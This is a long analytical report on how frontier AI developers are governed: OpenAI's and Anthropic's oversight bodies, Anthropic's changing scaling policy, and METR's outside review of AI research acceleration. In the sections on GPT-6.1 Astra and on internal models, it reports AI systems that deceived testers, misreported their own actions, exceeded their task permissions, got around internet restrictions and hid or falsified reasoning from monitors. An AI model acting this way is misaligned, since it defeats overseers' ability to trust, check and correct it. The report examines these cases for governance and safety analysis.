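Fried and Reiter know of no other AI company with a body of this kind. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so their parent companies' boards have the final say. SpaceX's stock market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk. At Meta, activist shareholders tried for years to raise concerns at annual meetings, and the company resisted. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety.

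One person in firm control can act quickly. If Musk decided that a model was dangerous, he could probably stop it the same day. But if he wrongly thought it was safe, a worried engineer would have nobody above Musk to appeal to.

| Who | What they can stop | How they would hear of a danger | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's board | Any company decision, by replacing the company's directors | Nearly all its members sit on the company's board | Its own members; the attorneys general can intervene |
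| OpenAI's safety committee | Company actions relating to safety and security, including releases | It reviews safety in development and deployment | The Foundation's board, within the states' terms |
| Anthropic's trust | Nothing directly; it can replace four of seven directors | Notice of some transactions, and what directors pass on | Trustees choose their successors; founders and employees together can overrule the trust |
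| Anthropic's founders | Most things, as executives | They run the company | The board can dismiss them as executives |
| Boards of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX | Any company decision | Mostly from executives | Shareholders, with power at SpaceX concentrated in Musk |

### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter think that bodies like OpenAI's Foundation can be worse than useless. They call the members of such bodies "guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and who answer only to themselves. The only earlier example they know of is at Ben & Jerry's, the American ice-cream maker.

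When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission while Unilever ran its operations and finances. For about twenty years, the two sides settled their disputes privately. Then, in July 2021, the board announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost more in market value during the dispute than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, although the directors had wanted to end sales in Israel, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream there.

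So the guardians harmed investors and defeated their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman stayed while safety-minded researchers and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. They blame a lack of accountability. Nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward guardians for achieving it, and investors cannot dismiss them for judging it badly.

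Such conflicts are milder when the guardians need the company to make money. The Hershey Trust controls a chocolate company and uses the income to support a school, so the trustees and other shareholders both want profits. OpenAI's Foundation also gains when the company does well, but its stated mission may require it to give up profitable work.

Two cases are limited evidence, and Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of them. The guardians in both cases may instead have lost because they had too little practical power. They took a public stand but relied on other people to carry it out. Unilever controlled the ice-cream business, and OpenAI could not run without its staff. If so, making the guardians easier to dismiss would not have helped.

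Public disasters are also much easier to find than quiet successes. Ben & Jerry's directors may have prevented some bad decisions during their twenty years of private disputes, and no outsider would know. Unilever's investors lost money, whereas the case for guardians at an AI company rests on failures that money could not repair. Fried and Reiter recognise this, and say they do not know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society.

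They view Anthropic's original design more favourably, because shareholders could remove trustees who behaved unreasonably. They expect the threat of removal alone to keep trustees moderate, and they doubt that a large majority of shareholders would remove trustees who were protecting humanity from a real danger. That is plausible if shareholders can recognise the danger, but shareholders would know less about it than the trustees and would be listening to executives who thought the trustees were wrong.

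Some critics instead argue that guardians do too little, because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. OpenAI's current directors joined just after the company had defeated their predecessors, and may have been chosen partly because people expected them to behave differently. Fried and Reiter think another revolt by the guardians is unlikely in the short run, and worry more about later decades, when different people will hold the same powers.

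### How a board finds out

OpenAI's directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT only after it happened, according to press reports that Fried and Reiter cite. A board that isn't told about a dangerous release beforehand cannot stop it, even if it has the legal power to do so.

Delaware courts expect directors to make some effort to stay informed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, after listeria in its products killed three people. Managers had seen tests that found the bacteria, but the board had no regular way of learning about food safety problems. Directors of an AI developer might face a similar suit if they had no system for keeping informed about the main danger their company creates. But the law on food safety is much more developed than the law on AI safety, so a court might expect less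 of AI developers' directors.

A safety officer is the board's most direct source of information. This senior employee judges whether a step is safe enough and reports to the board. If the chief executive sets the officer's pay and can dismiss them, the board may hear only the objections that the chief executive tolerates. The board can reduce this problem by making decisions about the officer's pay and dismissal itself, and by meeting the officer without other executives present. It can also let the officer delay a release for a few days until directors can meet.

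Internal auditors check whether staff follow the company's rules. To be useful, they should report to a board committee, not to the managers whose work they check. For example, an auditor could randomly pick 30 decisions that gave AI systems wider access and check whether the required tests came first. If staff had skipped the tests in 10% of cases, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one such case. If they had skipped them in 1%, the chance would be about 26%. An auditor can do this check without judging whether a model is dangerous, but won't notice if the tests themselves are poor.

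Staff often know about a problem first. If serious concerns have to pass through four managers to reach the board, and each manager passes on 70% of those they receive, only about 24% will get there. If instead ten people know about a problem, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it through a confidential line to the board, the chance that at least one does so is about 89%. That chance would be much lower if all ten feared for their jobs or their shares, which is one reason legal protection for whistleblowers matters.

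American law requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept confidential, anonymous complaints about accounting. Anthropic now has to do this, and could use the same channel for concerns about its models. If complaints also went to the trustees, they would hear of a danger even if the founders and directors disagreed with the warning. Somebody would have to sort the serious reports from the mistaken ones, but without such a channel, a company often learns of a problem only when someone resigns. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but by then the company had lost one of the people best placed to correct the problem.

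### How hard should it be to remove a guardian?

Suppose a guardian blocks ten releases over several years. Nine of the models would have been harmless, and one would have caused an irreversible failure. Each mistaken block does 5 units of harm, and the failure would do 100. If nobody can overrule the guardian, the mistaken blocks do 45 units of harm in total.

If shareholders can overrule the guardian and reverse 80% of the mistaken blocks, they save 36. But if the chance that they also reverse the correct block is above 36%, the power to overrule does more harm than good. If the failure would cost 1,000, that limit falls to 3.6%. Shareholders would then need to be extremely good at telling a real danger from a false alarm, even though executives would probably tell them that all ten were false alarms. This supports making guardians harder to remove as models become more dangerous, as Anthropic's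 advisers intended.

The calculation assumes that the guardian's worst mistake is to block something harmless. But trustees who choose their own successors could also become corrupt or come under someone's influence, and trustees who control a board can decide who runs the company's most capable AI. If nobody could remove them, they might cause the kind of irreversible failure they were meant to prevent. An owner's attempt to remove guardians can also lead to a long dispute. In December 2025 Ben & Jerry's new owner introduced term limits that forced out the chair of its independent board, and former directors went to court over the change.

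A company could reduce this risk by separating the power to halt an AI model from the power to choose who runs the company. A guardian who can only halt a model may waste a great deal of money, but cannot direct the AI towards their own ends. OpenAI's safety committee is close to this arrangement, but the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are not, because both can choose directors.

The power to halt could then be hard to take away, while shareholders or a court could more easily replace people who misused the power to appoint. Each halt could expire after, say, 90 days unless the guardian gave fresh reasons for it. A vote to remove the guardian could take effect six months later, so that executives could not use it to push through the disputed release. None of this would help if the company had used the model internally for months before the guardian heard about it.

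## Do the companies' own safety rules bind them?

Trustees and directors can halt a model more easily if the company has already agreed what would make one too dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework for this purpose. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold for it. Staff test new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company applies stronger safeguards or holds the model back until they are ready.

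California's law requires large developers to publish a framework, but the companies choose most of what goes into it. The people who write these rules usually also interpret and revise them.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates research. It focuses on AI research because faster progress there could bring every other danger sooner. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation.

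A doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains its models with three times as much computing power, and its methods become three times as efficient. Its "effective" computing power then grows 9-fold in one year and 81-fold in two. If it grows 81-fold in a single year, progress has doubled. Extra staff or chips could explain part of the increase, so Anthropic has to judge how much is due to automation. The trend must also look likely to speed up further.

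No single test can settle this, so staff have to estimate the pace from benchmark results, which appear after the research that produced them. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned against it. If such an estimate has a standard error of 0.2, there is about a 44% chance that the true figure is 2 or more. When the estimate is this close, the result depends heavily on who makes the judgment.

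Anthropic has two lists of safeguards for this threshold. One is its own plan, which is to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for trouble, and examine its models' behaviour systematically. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic reported in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had reached a version of that last goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system's results on biological weapons with the outsiders' results.

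Anthropic's stricter list of safety measures is a recommendation for the whole industry. Under it, a developer should have a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. The developer should have controls that stop its own chief executive from misusing the model. It should show that the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own, while allowing for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence. Anthropic hopes to promote these measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

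So the last step of the sequence, stopping, is mostly missing. Anthropic may pause whenever it wants, but it does not have to if it reaches the threshold before its safeguards are finished. It promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on its rivals.

### Who decides?

Anthropic issues a risk report every three to six months. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and use it to decide what to develop or deploy. The officer is Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards.

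The board and the trust get a real vote in one case. Both must approve the report if Anthropic's argument for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous too. This is the strongest check in the policy. However, somebody has to decide that the argument plays a "major role", and McCandlish's job includes settling how to interpret the policy. He is also one of the people deciding whether to go ahead, so the company has little need of formal exceptions.

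The policy covers internal deployment. Risk reports must include internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, in particular any that do large-scale research without human help. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a review before internal deployment. But if Anthropic finds between reports that an internal model is significantly riskier, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and the model may be in use during that time.

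OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has two levels, High and Critical. An internal group advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards are good enough. The leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision. OpenAI tests models it plans to release and some important agents it uses internally. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. At all three companies, executives or internal bodies normally make the first decision, and anyone more independent who disagrees has to overrule them.

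### Eight revisions in under three years

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It has kept a public record of the changes, which makes it the easiest company to study.

| Date | Main change | Effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longer gaps between full assessments | Looser | Staff were rushing the tests |
| October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Tighter | Progress could outrun the company's ability to assess it |
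| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; no promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed | Abilities do not come in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Main security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Misuse by many users mattered more than theft by a few employees |
| February 2026 | Strictest safeguards become recommendations to the industry; regular risk reports begin | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure | One careful company cannot make the world safe |
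| Early April 2026 | Doubling refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Probably looser | Readers found the wording unclear |
| Late April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter | None stated |
| May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear | To match the danger better |
| July 2026 | Research threshold requires overall progress to speed up; fewer staff see unredacted reports | Looser | To capture runaway acceleration; to protect sensitive information |

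The most important change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was the February 2026 rewrite, which gives outsiders more information but commits the company to less. Until then, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, except where a rival went ahead without them. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model if it was far enough below the next threshold, or if it had passed that threshold and had the required safeguards. Anthropic (2026) said it had learned much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from two years of experience.

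Several changes came just as a rule was about to matter. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The July change came a week before the date on which, in METR's view, Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

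A critic could reasonably conclude that the company moves its threshold whenever it gets close. But people also tend to discover a rule's flaws when they first apply it, and the July change has a sensible explanation of this kind. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research, but other sources of progress dry up, so overall progress stays the same. Anthropic concluded that this would not be the runaway acceleration it had meant to catch. Outsiders can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right, so a company that wants to be trusted on this should avoid changing a threshold while it is judging a model against it.

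### When a rival is less careful

Anthropic's earlier policy had a clause that let it lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, welcomes the openness of such conditional rules but notes that this one only relaxes a commitment. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed and announce the adjustment, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's.

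Before Anthropic rewrote its safety rules in 2026, a rival's carelessness justified an exception to them. Now Anthropic's firmest promises apply only if its rivals are careful or far behind.

Anthropic will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, if it has developed or is about to develop a model that crosses the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. This may rarely apply. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

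If competitors are close, Anthropic promises to match their protection, delaying if necessary, once it has strong evidence that all of them can contain the risk. One secretive company is therefore enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If there were four such competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing that evidence, the chance that all four would do so is only 41%. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

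Anthropic defends its position by arguing that if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The argument is plausible, but it requires that stopping greatly increase the risk from the companies that continue. Suppose two companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure. The chance of at least one failure is 9.75% if both continue and 5% if one stops. Stopping makes things worse only if it raises the other company's risk above 9.75%, for instance because that company loses access to the first one's safety research.

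### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it had shelved the release because the model had failed to meet its standards in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately report what it had done and, without checking first, went beyond the tasks it had permission to carry out.

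OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety failures at a bad time for its business, just before its annual developer conference and on the same day Anthropic launched a rival model. This is good evidence that a developer's own tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would have done the same without outside pressure. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without external safety checks, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports.

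The tests also caught a model that misbehaved openly enough to fail them. OpenAI plans to train the underlying model further for later versions, and will presumably test those too. Suppose a deceptive model has an independent 10% chance of passing the tests after each round of retraining. Over five rounds, the chance that it passes at least once is about 41%. OpenAI could reduce this problem by keeping some tests hidden from the training team and using each only once.

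Jain said that OpenAI's bar was particularly high for models it releases to users. That is understandable for a consumer product, but a model that hides its actions and exceeds its permissions may be more dangerous inside the company, where it could work on OpenAI's own software. However, OpenAI was cautious about training too. Asianet Newsable reports that training of OpenAI's most advanced models was still on hold at the time, after an agent got around internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot.

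### A threshold met on expectation

Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its research threshold. According to Zinner, the company warned in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and said it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

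A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have crossed the threshold, although it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other where the company is heading. The policy requires a full external review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If no current model has, Anthropic itself can meet the threshold without having to commission the review. It had already let METR examine part of its August report anyway.

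It was sensible to let expectations count. If a rule meant to prevent irreversible failures relied only on benchmark results, a company would learn about faster progress too late to prepare. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic had METR leave forecasts for future models out of its published assessment, saying such details could help competitors. Anthropic did not identify in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and it said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

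The most restrictive steps came three weeks later. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had recently paused general releases of new frontier models. It had also postponed the first phase of training for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was still unhappy with its security. During the delay, it moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

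These measures went further than one critic had expected. After reading the October filing, thezvi concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and that its business plan depended on using AI to improve AI. A delay of at least six weeks is a real disadvantage in a close race. The 14-day waiting period is less impressive, because Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a new generation of models every six months, and the wait held up the whole next generation, 14 days would add about 8% to each cycle, while 60 to 90 days would add between a third and a half.

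Amodei described the training delay as a proactive choice. The July policy listed neither the delay nor the 14-day wait among its safeguards for the threshold. Anthropic's executives went beyond their written rules and could withdraw the extra measures just as freely.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the companies can fix this, while others want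 them to stop training new models.

The sources were anonymous, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Mills does not say what share of employees agree with the sources. Still, Anthropic's pause in releases and OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that managers share at least some of the concern.

One proposal is for companies to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell specialised products based on them. This would prevent the public from misusing the models directly, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A model could still interfere with the company's research, and a thief could still steal the weights. A few executives would also control abilities that nobody else had.

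Withholding the most dangerous models from public release would weaken frameworks whose strictest checks come just before release, since those models would never undergo them. A company that adopted this plan should move those checks to before staff first use the model for real work, and for the largest models to before training begins. Some of this is already happening. Anthropic has raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation, and OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

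### Changing the rules without wearing them down

The early rules did need revising, because the companies knew little when they wrote them. Anthropic originally promised full assessments every three months, but found that staff were rushing through tests when they should have been improving them. It had also promised a safety margin that would cover a sixfold increase in scale, but nobody could predict such a margin with confidence. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic would have had a better compliance record if it had kept to the original text, but its evidence about its models would have been worse.

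The World Internet Conference also calls for regular reassessment as evidence accumulates. The geneticists of the 1970s relaxed their rules because experiments had made the danger look smaller. But Anthropic rewrote its safety rules in February 2026 mainly because its rivals might not be careful, which is not evidence that its models had become less dangerous.

A company might relax a safety rule because the danger has turned out to be smaller than expected, because the rule measured the wrong thing, or because compliance has become too expensive. The first is a good reason. The second justifies replacing the rule with one that protects at least as well. Cost should not be enough when a failure would be irreversible, though companies will often be tempted to present it as one of the other two reasons. Small concessions also add up, since eight revisions that each allowed 10% more risk would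 together allow more than twice as much risk as the original rule.

A better procedure would let a company tighten its rules quickly but make it wait before relaxing them. The officer in charge could add a safeguard the same day. To remove one, the company would have to publish the new text, its reasons and its evidence, then wait 90 days. At present, Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect. The old rule would still apply to any model the company had already begun to train, so nobody could lower a threshold after seeing how close a model was to it.

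An outside body should have to agree before a company loosens a rule. Anthropic's board must consult the trust about changes to the policy but does not need its consent. The trust already approves the choice of external reviewers, so it could also approve relaxations, with those reviewers advising it on technical questions. The company and the trust might disagree about whether a change loosens a rule, as the July revision shows. It would be safest to treat every change to a threshold as a relaxation unless the trust agrees that it is not.

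Fixed review dates would stop a temporary rule from lasting forever because nobody revisited it. The rule should stay in force if a review is late; otherwise a company could escape it by doing nothing. Review dates should depend on progress as well as the calendar. In the earlier example, effective computing normally grows 9-fold in a year, so it triples in six months. If the pace of progress doubles, it grows 9-fold in six months, and a twice-yearly review has to cover as much change as a yearly one did. Anthropic's 2024 policy dealt with this by also requiring an assessment whenever effective computing had grown fourfold.

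The main danger of such a system is that companies would write weaker rules to begin with. An executive who knows a strict threshold will be hard to undo may prefer a vague one. Mengesha notes that companies already resist precise triggers because they limit managers' freedom, and that false alarms create pressure to lower standards. The slow procedure should therefore apply only to the few rules meant to prevent irreversible failures, and a company should be able to change the rest as easily as it does now.

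A company can still abolish the procedure if it exists only in a policy. It could make this harder by writing the procedure into its charter, which a Delaware company normally can't amend without a shareholder vote. Mengesha also suggests a bond that a company would lose if it failed to act when one of its declared triggers was met. The bond would have to be very large to matter to a company that expected to earn tens of billions of dollars from the model it was supposed to hold back.

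## Who outside the company can check what it says?

A bond of that kind works only if somebody can tell whether the company has reached the trigger. The company now usually decides this itself, using data that few outsiders have seen.

Some outsiders saw more of Anthropic's records in 2026, when METR spent eleven weeks studying them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers had to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

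### What a checker needs

The access a checker needs depends on the question. Using a model helps a checker find out whether it deceives people. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. Past test results, and staff who can explain them, are more useful for finding out how fast a company is improving its models.

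A checker who sees only the company's written account can find bad reasoning, but not facts that the company left out or doesn't know. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests. Nobody could have found that gap by reading the company's previous report more carefully.

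Checkers also need to be competent enough to recognize a weak argument, even when its conclusion is true. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. With Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

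A competent checker with full access may still keep quiet about a problem if the company pays it, can replace it or can block its report. Publishing a finding achieves little unless somebody has to respond. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, can take an ignored problem to a company's board, but AI evaluators rarely have that authority.

### Nonprofits, government institutes and licensed auditors

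Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral body should test AI models, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its funding is therefore fairly independent, but METR can examine a company's internal data only with that company's permission.

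Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government, which set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Taxpayers fund it, and it can draw on secret government knowledge about weapons that a nonprofit would struggle to obtain. It has tested models before release with the companies' agreement, but it is not a regulator and cannot stop a release. When it first published test results, in May 2024, it referred to the five models by colour instead of naming them.

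At about the same time, the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of this work in January 2025, and the institute's director left soon afterwards. That June the Commerce Secretary renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He narrowed its focus to national security, voluntary standards and the abilities of foreign AI systems, and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

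The centre kept the job of testing models, but Congress had never set the institute's duties in law, so a new administration was free to rewrite them within months. An evaluator that depends on a minister's support may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass an industry the minister favours.

Under bills proposed in several US states, the state would license private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to certify developers that met a suitable safety standard. Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits. Private auditors could hire specialists faster than a government can, and the state could withdraw a bad auditor's licence. But developers might shop around for the most lenient auditor, and auditors might compete for their business by being lenient.

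| Checker | Who pays | How it gains access | Who controls publication | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; companies provide free use of models | By invitation | METR, usually subject to the company's redactions | Publicity |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | By agreement | The institute, within its agreements with companies | Advice to the company and the government |
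| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | American taxpayers | By agreement, or by testing public models | The centre, under the Commerce Department | Advice to the company and other agencies |
| Independent verification organisations, as proposed | Mostly developers | A developer applies for certification | Depends on the bill | Loss of certification and its legal benefits |

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Voluntary access has grown, but it could shrink again, since a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can decline to invite that evaluator back.

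### Eleven weeks of records and interviews

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around fifteen interviews. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, and the company's spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

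The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of successive models rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic reported a factor of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public has not seen. METR could place these models on the same timeline as released ones by using the date on which most of Anthropic's employees gained access to them.

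The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that it covers errors in the models' scores but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

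Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025. In the example, if its normal pace was 13 points a year, 19 points would be a speed-up of less than 1.5 times. METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have understated its progress, or that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than other developers did.

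METR weighed all this along with the interviews and with evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It is less certain how far the gains extend to open-ended work, where results are hard to grade.

METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this figure very uncertain. On the simplest reading, a company that has doubled its pace would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest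 factor. AI was mostly assisting researchers, and could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

Anthropic's employees perceived a much larger effect, saying on average in informal polls in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave these answers little weight, with good reason. In an earlier trial, it had found that software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools were speeding them up.

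The twelvefold figure could be accurate and still be consistent with METR's result. If AI makes half the work on a project 12 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. thezvi takes this as a sign that AI could take over its own development within about a year if the trend continues. METR's finding is a weak basis for that forecast, because METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information and said it was not confident in its latest view.

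### What Anthropic had said in August

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up below a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible.

METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because Anthropic's public sentence fairly described its best estimate but would have led most readers to think the company was comfortably below its threshold. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, even if they had crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

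The correction also came late. METR published its review on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, it would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. A check this slow can still improve the next report, but it cannot inform the decisions the company made in the meantime.

### Secrets that are also evidence

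METR sent Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. The company removed estimates of how quickly its methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks, and other material. METR could say where its conclusions depended on the removed material, but not what that material was.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

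This is a real argument about safety, but a company with something to hide could also make it, and outsiders can't tell which motive lay behind a particular redaction. It would help if someone with no stake in the company read the full text and decided which passages would be useful to a rival. A government institute could do this, or an arbitrator accepted by both the company and the evaluator. The full report could also go to people whose work involves keeping secrets. thezvi repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the report.

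Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October, it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is currently in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise publicly.

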